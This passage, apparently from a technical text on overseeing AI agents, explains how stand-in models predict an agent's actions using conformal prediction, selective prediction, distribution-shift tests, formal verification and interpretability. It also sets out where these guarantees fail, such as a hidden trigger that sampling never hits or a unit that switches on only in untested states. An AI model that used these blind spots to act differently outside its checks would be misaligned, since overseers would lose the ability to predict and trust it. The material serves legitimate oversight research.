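A certified region comes with one error rate for all the states inside it, but an overseer usually wants an error bar on the prediction for a single state. A Gaussian process provides one, but only under strong assumptions about the function it approximates. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, requires no assumptions about how the stand-in or the original works. It predicts a set of possible actions instead of a single action, and the set is larger where the stand-in's predictions are less certain.

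### From calibration scores to a set of actions

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe for any model that assigns a probability to each answer. For a stand-in, the steps are:

1. Draw n fresh states that played no part in building the stand-in, and query the original in each.
2. Give each state a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the stand-in assigned to the original's action. A high score means the stand-in was badly wrong.
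3. Choose an error allowance α. The cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. In a new state, predict the set of all actions to which the stand-in gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

Take the charging robot, with its battery evenly spread between 20 and 50, the only levels at which its decision depends on distance. A stand-in that knows only the battery level can give charging a probability of (50 − b)/30, which is the share of distances at which the original charges. Suppose 19 fresh states produce these scores, in order:

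0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.20, 0.23, 0.27, 0.30, 0.33, 0.37, 0.40, 0.43, 0.50, 0.57, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80

With α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is 0.70 and the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.30. The set is {charge} when b is below 29, {carry on} when b is above 41, and {charge, carry on} in between.

The set is guaranteed to contain the original's action with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this probability coverage, but "hit rate" is a clearer name because the probability is unrelated to the coverage of a region. The guarantee holds because, if the new state is drawn in the same way as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case it doesn't exceed the cutoff.

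This argument requires the calibration states and the new state to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive steps of a run generally aren't. A state that the overseer asks about because it looks strange generally isn't exchangeable with the calibration states either. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that choosing the best of several stand-ins by their results on the calibration states also voids the guarantee.

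The guarantee holds even if the stand-in's probabilities are random noise, though the sets would then be useless. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 19 states and α = 10%, the true hit rate is below 90% for 42% of samples and below 80% for 8% of them. With 1,000 states, it is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates. Certifying a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence requires a stricter cutoff and at least 29 calibration states, even if the cutoff is the highest score.

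### What a single-action set is worth

Predictions from sets with one action can be wrong more often than the allowance, so a single-action set doesn't by itself show that the simplified model can be trusted in that state. In the example, 60% of states get such a set. The sets miss the robot's action in 9% of all states, and every miss is in a single-action set, because a set with both actions can't miss. The single-action predictions are therefore wrong in 9% / 60% = 15% of the states that get them, which exceeds the 10% allowance.

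Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study this way of using conformal prediction when there are two possible answers. They found that earlier papers had used several different formulas for the error rate of single-answer sets, none of them quite right for the setting in which it was applied. If the sets miss in exactly a share α of states, the rate is

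error rate of single-action sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-action sets.

Empty sets appear when the stand-in is more accurate than the target requires. The robot's stand-in picks the right action at 92.5% of battery levels from 0 to 100. With an allowed miss rate of 10% and plenty of calibration data, the procedure can miss more often than the stand-in does, so it returns no action between about b = 32.7 and b = 37.3. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign of novelty and a two-answer set as a sign of ambiguity. That interpretation is wrong here because these battery levels are familiar and are where the decision is most ambiguous.

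One can also tune the prediction sets to contain a single answer more often. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this at a fixed hit rate, often reducing the share of sets without exactly one answer by about 20% while slightly increasing the average set size. The overseer gets more definite predictions, but the guarantee is still an average over all states.

The 90% is an average over states, so it doesn't guarantee 90% in any particular state. For the robot, none of the single-action sets are wrong at distances between 30 and 70, but 42% are wrong beyond 90. At d = 90 and b = 42, the set is {carry on}, but the original policy's threshold is 47, so the robot charges. The set is therefore wrong every time the robot is in that state.

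### The limit on guarantees for each state

Ideally, the hit rate would be at least 90% in every state. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee this and still give useful error bars without assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor predicting how far a patient's blood pressure will fall to show why this matters. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

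Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove a version that also covers finite sets of actions. They assume the states vary continuously, so no exact state has a positive probability of occurring. Any method that guarantees 90% coverage in each state, whatever the distribution, must then include each action in each state's set at least 90% of the time, even actions the agent never takes.

The reason is that, for any state x and action y, there could be a second world identical to the first except that x occurs with a tiny probability ε and the agent always does y there. A method that meets its guarantee in the second world must include y at x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n states contains x in that world with probability at most nε, so the method almost never has data that distinguish the two worlds. It must therefore include y at x in the first world too, with probability at least 90%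 − nε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. For an overseer, the second world is an agent with a hidden trigger, which no amount of random sampling can rule out if the sample never hits it.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee: a hit rate of 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Cutting the overall miss rate to 0.5% trivially achieves this, because the miss rate in such a group is then at most 5%, by the same arithmetic that bounds a stand-in's error rate in a region. They proved that, without further assumptions, no method does essentially better on the average length of its prediction intervals.

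These theorems cover methods that learn only from sampled states and the original policy's answers to them. They imply that an overseer with only this data should decide which groups of states matter instead of looking for a cleverer error bar. They don't apply to someone who can read the original's weights and prove things about the function they compute, or who knows how quickly the original's scores can change.

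### Groups chosen in advance and known shifts

The overseer can guarantee hit rates separately for a modest number of groups. The overseer fixes the groups before looking at the calibration data, sorts the calibration states into them and computes a cutoff for each group. A group needs at least about 1/α calibration states, or its sets will contain every action.

Suppose the overseer splits the robot's states at distances of 30 and 70 and has plenty of data. With the single cutoff of 0.70, the hit rate beyond 70 was only 85%. A separate cutoff of about 0.755 raises it to 90%, and the robot's set now contains both actions from b = 27 to b = 43. But in the middle group the hit rate falls from 100% to 90%, because the procedure allows misses up to the target rate. Barber and colleagues' method for overlapping groups would avoid this drop. It calibrates a cutoff for every sufficiently common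 group that contains the state, including the group of all states, and applies the highest one.

The limit on the number of groups depends on how flexible their shapes are. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the shapes can separate in every possible way. For balls in d dimensions it is d + 1, so for the 14 observations of Farooq and Iqbal's drones it is 15. Barber and colleagues' method is close to the best of its kind if the VC dimension is well below δn/log²n, where δ is the smallest group's share and n is the number of calibration states. For δ = 10% and n = 100,000, δn/log²n is about 75.

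The overseer can also group states by the action the agent takes, and require that the predicted set include a given dangerous action in at least 99% of the states where the agent takes it. I expect this to be the most useful variant for oversight, since missing a dangerous action is usually worse than a false alarm. It needs at least 99 calibration states in which the agent took the action, and these may be hard to collect.

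Reweighting deals with a change in how often each state occurs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that reads medical scans, calibrated on half infants and half adults and then used where only 5% of patients are infants. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration,

which is 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults. The cutoff is then the weighted version of the same quantile, with the new case's own weight included in the total. The price is a smaller effective sample. With these weights, 1,000 calibration cases are worth about 550.

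The method assumes that only the inputs have changed and the correct answer for each input is still the same. This is often doubtful in medicine, but it is true by definition for a frozen policy, provided the recorded state includes everything the action depends on. However, w(x) is hard to know. If the robot starts working beyond d = 100, where there are no calibration states, the correct weight is infinite and the set contains every action. That is the right result, but an overseer who has to estimate the weights may not get it.

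When the shift is unknown, the hit rate can fall by up to twice the average distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. An average distance of 0.05 could lower a 90% hit rate to 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates acknowledge that nobody knows these distances exactly. In their weather example, they calibrated on recent data. This restored the hit rate soon after a sudden change but came with no formal bound.

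### Declining to predict

A stand-in may also decline to answer. This is *selective prediction*, and its theory goes back to papers by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule is to answer only when the most probable answer has a probability above some threshold, and it is optimal if the probabilities are correct. For the robot with its battery between 20 and 50, they are correct, and the trade looks like this:

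| Lowest probability accepted | States with a prediction | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 4% | 1% |

The trade is this bad because the stand-in doesn't know the distance. Abstaining can't replace a missing variable.

Selective prediction controls the error rate among the predictions made, which is what matters for a region of trust. Angelopoulos and Bates certify this rate by computing a binomial upper limit on it at each threshold. They start at the strictest threshold and relax it until the limit first exceeds the target. Because the scan stops at the first failure, it needs no correction for the number of thresholds. It can certify a threshold wrongly only if it passes the first one whose true error rate exceeds the target, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In practice, the scan has to start at a threshold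 that keeps enough states for the limit to fall below the target.

### Testing new states without labels

All of this needs either the same distribution or a known shift. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask what a learner can guarantee about an arbitrary new distribution. It receives labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. For a stand-in, these are old states with the agent's actions and new states without them. The learner either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier, and it must meet two conditions:

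- **Soundness.** If it accepts, then with high probability the classifier's error rate on the new distribution is at most a small ε.
- **Completeness.** If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts with high probability.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy soundness by always rejecting.

The soundness condition above assumes that some rule in the chosen class, such as decision trees of a certain size, is right about every old and new state. Otherwise the bound becomes a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, where

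λ = the smallest value, over all rules f in the class, of (error of f on old states + error of f on new states).

Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid a term of this order.

Their most general test compares *moments*, the averages of products of up to k variables. The learner rejects the new states if their moments differ from those of the old distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the old labels and predicts from the polynomial's sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old states are also close on the new ones. The rule to be learned must also fit between an upper and a lower polynomial that are close together on average.

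The number of moments grows quickly, reaching 316,251 with 50 variables and k = 4. For decision trees with s leaves, the running time is d raised to a multiple of log(s/ε). Farooq and Iqbal's trees have 50 features and about 1,800 branching points. If the exponent were simply the base-2 logarithm, running the method on them with ε = 5% would take around 50¹⁵, or 3 × 10²⁵, steps. The result also requires the old inputs to be independent, evenly balanced bits, which an agent's states are not.

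Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, without assumptions about the old distribution, rejecting whole distributions is as hard as deciding whether to abstain on each new input. Researchers already believed that deciding input by input was intractable, even for rules with a single straight boundary. Completeness is also a weak guarantee, because it lets the learner reject after the slightest shift. *Tolerant* versions, such as the one in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), must also accept small shifts.

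Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach from classifiers to neural networks with numerical outputs, such as a steering angle or the scores behind an action. If their learner accepts, its error on the new distribution is at most

(best error in the class on old data) + λ + ε,

with errors measured as root mean squares. They assume that extreme inputs are rare in the old distribution and that the outputs are not too wild in either, but they assume nothing else about the new inputs. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For deeper networks of a general kind it contains a factor of 2 to the power k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t the depth. With k = 64, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, that exponent is about 20,000,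 even ignoring constants. The theorem is a real advance, but nobody could run the general algorithm on a typical policy network. Its output is also a polynomial-like formula that people can't read.

### Predictions that are right if the class is right

*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) guarantees individual predictions instead. The learner considers every rule in the class that fits all the labelled data and predicts only where these rules agree. Each prediction it makes must be correct, as long as the true rule is in the class. It abstains where the rules disagree, and no learner with the same guarantee could make a prediction there.

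Suppose the robot's data rule out every boundary except those between b = 19 + 0.3d and b = 21 + 0.3d. The learner then abstains in the narrow strip between those lines and predicts everywhere else, even at d = 150. It can also give each prediction a *reliability radius*, which is how far someone could have shifted the state without making the prediction wrong. At d = 50 and b = 40, the nearest possible boundary is 3.8 away, so sensor noise smaller than that cannot make the prediction wrong.

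A distribution shift can't invalidate these predictions and only changes how often the learner abstains. But this is true only if the class contains the robot's policy. If the policy bends at d = 120, every straight line that fits the old data will agree on the wrong action in many states at d = 150.

### What λ means for an overseer

Suppose the old states have distances up to 50, the new ones have distances from 50 to 100, and the battery is evenly spread from 0 to 100. If the class contains only rules like "charge when b is below c", the best choice is c = 35. This rule is wrong in 7.5% of old states and 7.5% of new ones, so λ is their sum, 15%. The guarantee for classifiers is a multiple of λ. With a multiple of 3, it would be 45%, which is higher than the 42.5% error rate from always predicting "carry on" in the new states. If the class includes boundaries that slope with distance, λ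 is zero.

So the guarantee is weak whenever no simple model fits the agent in both old and new states, which is when an overseer most needs a guarantee. A richer class of models makes λ smaller, but the test then has to compare more moments and will reject more shifts. The overseer also can't calculate λ from the data available under the theory, because λ depends on the agent's actions in the new states.

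A variable missing from the logs, such as a new instruction in the agent's memory, has the same effect as a class that is too simple. The logged inputs look the same as before, so completeness requires the learner to accept, even though the agent may now act quite differently.

An overseer who can query the agent in the new states can get the labels that this theory does not use. If the stand-in agrees with the agent on 299 randomly sampled new states, its error rate there is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever λ is and however complicated the policy. This guarantee is simpler and much stronger, so querying is the better choice when it is available. Tests on unlabelled states are useful when a vendor controls the agent, when the logs don't contain enough to reconstruct the full state, or when each query is expensive. They can also run continuously as an alarm for when to make new queries.

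## Proving agreement over a whole region

A sample without errors can't prove that a whole region has none, but someone who can read the formulas behind both models sometimes can. For the charging robot, the proof is simple arithmetic. As d goes from 0 to 100, the original's threshold, 20 + 0.3d, rises from 20 to 50. The stand-in's threshold is always 35, so the two models must agree everywhere outside the band from 20 to 50. The area outside the band is 70% of the square, and the proof of agreement there is exact and required no queries.

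### Cutting the states into boxes

The same arithmetic settles much of the band if we apply it to small pieces. Take a box of states with distances from d₁ to d₂ and battery levels from b₁ to b₂. The original charges when the score 20 + 0.3d − b is positive. Over the box, this score lies between

20 + 0.3d₁ − b₂ and 20 + 0.3d₂ − b₁.

The original charges everywhere in the box if both numbers are positive, and carries on everywhere if both are negative. If the signs differ, its decision boundary runs through the box. The same rules apply to the stand-in's score, 35 − b. A box passes if both models make the same choice throughout.

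Suppose we cut the square into 400 boxes of side 5, where each box includes its lower edges but not its upper ones. 358 boxes pass, and they contain 89.5% of all states. In 18 boxes the models provably disagree everywhere, and the original's boundary crosses the other 24. With 10,000 boxes of side 1, 91.9% of states pass. The share can never exceed 92.5%, the stand-in's fidelity, so using even smaller boxes would add little. A program can avoid most of the extra work by splitting only the boxes that a boundary crosses.

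Together, the passing boxes form a region of trust. The region's description is long, but a computer can check whether a state is in the region by comparing a few numbers, without querying the original policy.

### Bounding a network's scores

Neural networks are harder to bound. Each unit of a typical network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the sum if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that over some box, a unit's sum x lies between −1 and 3. Its output is then at least 0 and at most 0.75(x + 1), the straight line that joins its outputs at the two ends. DeepPoly, a fast prover, bounds every unit's output between straight lines like these and carries the bounds through to the final scores. The true scores always lie within the bounds, so DeepPoly proves that one action scores highest throughout the box if the bounds show it. But the bounds get looser from layer to layer,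 and when they are too loose to settle the question, DeepPoly returns "unknown".

Exact solvers, such as Reluplex and Planet, split the problem into cases instead. Each unit follows one straight line when its sum is positive and another when it is negative, so the solver can handle each case exactly. It always reaches an answer given enough time, but a network with 300 units could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, solvers can discard most combinations early, and most sums keep the same sign over a small box. Smaller boxes are therefore easier to check, but it takes more of them to cover the region.

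### A compressed collision-avoidance table

Engineers have done such a proof for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu looks up the current situation in a large table and selects one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which leaves the aircraft free to continue. The situation consists of the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

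The table takes up about 4 gigabytes, and few memory devices of that size are suitable for aircraft. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network on the table's scores for 120 million states, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. Because a small error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, they put a heavier penalty on errors that made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. Where the table called for a turn, the network gave the same advisory 90–94% of the time, compared with 72–74% for a network trained with ordinary squared error. Over 1.5 million simulated encounters, it did better than the table on their measures of safety and performance. But they left open how to certify a network that differs from the table in unknown places.

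Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, found out where those places are and designed the system around them. They cut the states into boxes along the table's own grid lines, so that the table has an entry at every corner of every box. A box passes if

{advisories the network can give in the box} ⊆ {advisories the table gives for the box}.

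If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the corners include both "strong left" and "weak left", the network may give either.

DeepPoly checked every box first, in about 15 minutes for each set of networks. The exact solvers then took another 48 to 63 hours to work on the boxes that DeepPoly couldn't settle. Most of those boxes covered situations in which the system orders a turn, where the advisories have similar scores. When the other aircraft is more than 10,000 feet away, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so an overall agreement rate mostly reflects easy cases.

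The boxes that failed go into a *safety net*, which is an extract of the original table. In flight, a small program checks which box the aircraft is in, then uses the network's answer if that box passed and the table's answer if it failed. Storing the failed boxes took 974 kilobytes for a set of networks from earlier work, but about 4 kilobytes for each of the two new designs. At 24 bytes per box, roughly 41,000 of the 304,000 boxes failed for the earlier networks (13%) and about 170 for each new design (0.06%). The new networks learned from the whole table, and Damour and colleagues also measured their accuracy on it. This is acceptable here because the goal is to memorise the table, although it is normally bad practice because a model can score well by memorising its examples.

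The proof doesn't yet cover the whole system. Damour and colleagues fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second and the other aircraft's at 414, and assumed the two had already lost vertical separation. This left three variables and 304,000 boxes. With both speeds free, there would be about 36.8 million boxes, or 121 times as many. The exact solvers take 48 hours per 304,000 boxes, so they would need about eight months on the same hardware, which is slow but possible. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories, but this is an engineering judgement that the proof doesn't establish.

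They also write that the system's outputs will exactly match the table's. This follows only for the 87% of boxes in which the table gives a single advisory. In the others, the network may give one corner's advisory right beside a corner where the table gives a different one. The mismatch can't extend beyond the box, so it may well be harmless, but a certificate that allows no errors would have to exclude these boxes.

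A year earlier, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues had drawn the boxes differently for a related system for small drones. They merged neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into larger boxes, which left out the strips between entries where the advisory changes. If a network didn't give the right advisory throughout a box, the program split the box into four and tried again, until the pieces were small. They tested 36,375 randomly chosen boxes, about 1% of the total, and most took only seconds. In the median network, 99.66% of the tested volume passed, but in the worst only 67% did. Each pass is a proof, but the percentages are estimates from a sample, and they exclude the strips where errors are most likely.

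None of these box tests shows what happens over a long sequence of decisions, and researchers have found collisions when a compressed system flies whole encounters.

### The aviation standard

Aviation has no finished standard for certifying such a network. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked on one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. The standard was still a draft in late October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December, according to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page for its AI working group.

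The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment. It will also exclude the most safety-critical functions, which are levels A and B on aviation's scale from A to E. The compressed tables use an eligible kind of learning, because each table entry is a labelled example. The committee has left policies trained by reinforcement learning for a second edition, and in June 2027 EUROCAE plans to publish a study of what the first edition lacks for them. Regulators are also still developing their rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is moving toward separate requirements for each domain.

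### Comparing two networks at once

In the aircraft case, one of the two models was a table, so only the network needed bounding. If the stand-in is also a small network, the proof has to cover both networks. *Equivalence checking* uses a solver to search the region for a state where the two networks choose different actions. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the networks are equivalent in that region.

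Bounding the two models together can give a much tighter limit on their difference than bounding each separately. For the charging robot at distances from 40 to 60, with any battery level, the original's score, 20 + 0.3d − b, lies between −68 and 38, and the stand-in's score, 35 − b, lies between −65 and 35. From these ranges alone, the scores could differ by as much as 103, but that would require a full battery in one model and an empty one in the other. Both models always receive the same b, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The difference is 0.3d − 15, which lies between −3 and 3.

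Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, put both networks into a single optimisation problem with a shared input. They replace each unit by straight-line bounds, as DeepPoly does. Some earlier tools, such as ReluDiff, compare two networks unit by unit, but this method compares only the final scores and so works for networks of different designs. For each wrong answer, it finds a lower bound on

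(network 1's margin) − (network 2's margin),

where a network's margin is its score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. If the bound is at least zero for every wrong answer, network 1 is right throughout the region whenever network 2 is right. Baninajjar and colleagues call this *local implication*.

A one-way implication between the models can be enough for an overseer. When the charging robot is within 50 of its charger, the original's threshold never exceeds 35, so whenever the original charges, the stand-in predicts charging. The stand-in is wrong in 7.5% of these states, always because it predicts charging when the original carries on. If charging were the dangerous action, an overseer could rely on every prediction of "carry on" in this half of the square, even though the models aren't equivalent there.

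Baninajjar and colleagues compared image classifiers with smaller versions of themselves in tiny regions around single images. Each comparison took about 7 to 44 seconds. The table shows how much the range of possible margin differences narrowed when they bounded the networks together, for regions in which each pixel could change by at most 0.001.

| Smaller network | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
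|---|---|---|
| Same weights at lower precision | 98.7% | 98.2% |
| Smallest weights removed | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| New network trained to imitate the original | 32.8% | 8.8% |

The gain is largest when the two networks share most of their weights, probably because their internal values then rise and fall together. A stand-in is usually a new model trained to imitate the original, like the networks in the last row, so overseers will probably see the smaller gain.

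The published implication rates can understate how often one network implies another. In one experiment, separate proofs showed that three networks were all correct throughout the region around every tested image, so each implies the others in every region. Yet the joint method established implication in at most 57% of cases for any pair, and in none for one pair. It requires network 1's margin to be at least as large as network 2's, which is much stricter than requiring the same answer. Baninajjar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe how to adapt the method to test implication alone. On their medical datasets, the method also succeeded in fewer cases as the regions grew, and they couldn't tell whether this was because the networks differed more or because the bounds became looser.

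I think the most promising use of joint proofs in oversight is to renew certificates, which normally lapse when the agent changes. Suppose a developer stores the agent's weights at lower precision, then proves that the old and new versions choose the same action throughout a region. If the stand-in agreed with the old version everywhere in that region, it also agrees with the new one. Joint bounds work best in cases like this, where the two versions have nearly the same weights.

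Decision trees are even easier to check. Each leaf of an ordinary tree is a box with a single action, so the prover only has to prove or disprove that the original network chooses that action throughout the box. A tree with 1,800 branching points, like Farooq and Iqbal's, has 1,801 leaves, far fewer than the 304,000 boxes in the aircraft case. However, their trees branch on 50 hand-designed features, while the original networks take raw observations. Their leaves are therefore not boxes in the network's inputs, and the prover would also need a formula for each feature.

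### The margin test

A simpler argument avoids proving anything about individual boxes. Suppose the stand-in's score for every action is within ε of the original's. If the stand-in's best action beats its second-best by more than 2ε, the original must choose the same action. In the worst case, the original scores that action ε lower and another action ε higher, which narrows the gap by 2ε but still leaves that action ahead.

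Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, prove this and test it on small networks that choose among three actions. Their simpler model is a linear formula fitted to the features in the network's last hidden layer. In one example, a network chooses a low, medium or high bid in an electricity market. It scores them 13.91, 7.35 and −2.36, and the linear model scores them 14.06, 6.07 and −2.60. The largest error is 1.29, so the choices are guaranteed to match if the gap between the linear model's top two scores exceeds 2.57. The gap is 7.99, so they must match.

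| Task | Inputs that pass the test | Agreement on the others | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 95.5% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| Approval decisions from income data | 91.9% | 79.1% | 98.3% |
| Credit decisions from default data | 79.9% | 78.7% | 95.3% |

The models agreed on every input that passed the test, as the theorem requires. They also agreed on about four in five of the inputs that failed, so failing is only weak evidence of a disagreement.

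However, these results would not help an overseer predict what the original model chooses, because Yan and colleagues measure ε separately at each input by running both models, which already reveals the original's choice. For prediction, the test needs a value of ε established in advance for a whole region.

Sampling can provide an error bound. If ε is the largest error in 299 fresh states, then with 95% confidence the error exceeds ε in at most 1% of states. But if the two models choose the same action in all 299 states, that alone limits disagreement to 1% of states with the same confidence, so using the margin doesn't tighten the limit.

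For the charging robot at distances from 40 to 60, joint bounding showed that the stand-in's score and the original's never differ by more than 3. This bound replaces 2ε because the robot's score already measures the gap between its two actions. So whenever the stand-in's score is more than 3 from zero, which means b is below 32 or above 38, the original provably makes the same choice. One proof covers the whole strip, and the overseer needs only the stand-in to check whether a state qualifies.

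For real networks, such a test is practical only if the scores are close. Baninajjar and colleagues compared digit classifiers over regions of two sizes, and in the larger, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. There, the margins of the lower-precision copies differed from the original's by at most about 0.7 on average. With that bound, the original must make the same choice as a copy wherever the copy gives one answer at least twice the probability of any other. For the networks trained to imitate the original, the average bound was about 24, so one answer would have to be more than 20 billion times as probable as any other. Much of this gap may come from the imitators being more confident overall. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number doesn't change its choices, so a developer could rescale the stand-in's scores before computing the bound.

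### Why the aircraft proof was possible

ACAS Xu has few inputs, and Damour and colleagues had only three continuous variables left after fixing the others. Each additional variable multiplies the number of boxes. For the 180 variables of the Atari game Seaquest, even halving each variable's range would produce 2¹⁸⁰ boxes, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴. An overseer can still prove agreement with three of the 180 variables varying and the rest fixed, or in a small neighbourhood of one state. The result is exact, but it covers almost none of the state space unless the other variables really do stay fixed.

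Designers can also make the number of cases finite by having the deployed system round its inputs before they reach the network. They can then check agreement without a prover by running both models on every rounded state. For the 120 million states in the collision-avoidance table, this would take two minutes at a million states per second. With many more inputs, there would be too many states to check. This method also requires control over how the agent is deployed, and rounding may make the agent perform worse.

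The original was a table, so Damour and colleagues could list its advisories for each box. For an overseer, the original is usually a network and the stand-in is a simple rule or tree. The box test still works in this case, because it requires only one of the models to be easy to list. But the prover then needs the weights of the original network, which a vendor may not share. The network must also be small enough to analyse. The new collision-avoidance networks have around 300 units at most, and each further unit can double the number of cases that an exact solver has to consider. DeepPoly's kind of approximation scales better, but its bounds loosen as networks get deeper.

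Finally, aviation authorities had already accepted the table as a standard for how the system should behave. A network that provably matches it inherits that approval, at least for single decisions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no approved reference, so an overseer who proves that a tree matches it throughout a region can predict the policy's actions there with certainty but still has to judge whether those actions are acceptable.

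## Whether a stand-in built from the agent's internals can be trusted further

A proof of agreement covers only its own region, and a clean sample supports a claim only about the distribution it came from. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have an argument for trusting some stand-ins further:

1. The stand-in copies the mechanism that produces the original's behaviour.
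2. The same mechanism operates in states that nobody has tested.
3. So the stand-in predicts the original there too.

Someone who finds the formula 20 + 0.3d inside the charging robot's network can predict a threshold of 65 at d = 150 without testing there, provided the network still uses the formula at that distance. This reasoning isn't possible with a stand-in fitted only to inputs and outputs, such as "charge when b is below 35".

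Researchers test whether a network really uses such a formula by changing its internal values. At d = 10 and b = 30, the threshold is 23, so the robot carries on. A researcher can run the network at d = 90, where the threshold is 47, copy the internal value that seems to hold the threshold into the run at d = 10, and see whether the robot now charges, as the formula predicts. The share of such swaps that give the predicted action is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) write in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that higher accuracy justifies more confidence in using a simple causal model as a stand-in for the network, but that even a score of 100% covers only the interventions performed. Swaps between familiar states are therefore good evidence that the stand-in copies the mechanism in those states, but they provide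 no evidence that the mechanism still operates in unfamiliar ones.

### What internal access can reveal

Suppose the robot's network has one more unit, which outputs max(0, d − 130), so that its score for charging is

20 + 0.3d − b − 10 · max(0, d − 130).

The unit outputs zero in every state up to d = 100, so no test in that range can detect it. At d = 150 and b = 10, it lowers the score from 55 to −145, and the robot carries on with an almost empty battery. Anyone who reads the weights can work out that the unit switches on at d = 130.

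The weights can also reveal a dependence on a variable that the tests never varied. If every test took place at 20 degrees, the results can't show whether temperature matters, but the robot's actions provably don't depend on the temperature reading if every weight on it is zero. Training rarely leaves weights at exactly zero, so in practice the weights mostly help an overseer choose which variables to vary in the next tests, which behavioural tests can't do.

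Similar test scores can hide large differences of this kind. An older forum post, *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer*, compares two small networks that predict the next letter. Their losses were 1.24 and 1.40 on ordinary test data (lower is better), but 0.73 and 6.42 on one kind of unusual input. The author had also worked out from the internals that the network with the lower loss on those inputs mainly copies the letter five places back.

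### Bracket matching and code completion

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether simplified versions of a network still predict its behavior on new kinds of input. The networks are *transformers*, the type behind today's language models. A transformer contains *attention heads*. Each head computes a query vector for the current position in a text and a key vector for every position so far, and it takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

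The first networks learned to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. A string's structure is its pattern of opening and closing brackets, whatever their types. After training on 200,000 strings, the networks were perfect on new strings with structures seen in training and almost perfect on strings with new structures. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

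Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second of the two attention layers in three ways:

- **Projection** keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention** gives all the attention to the best-matching position. It uses no data.

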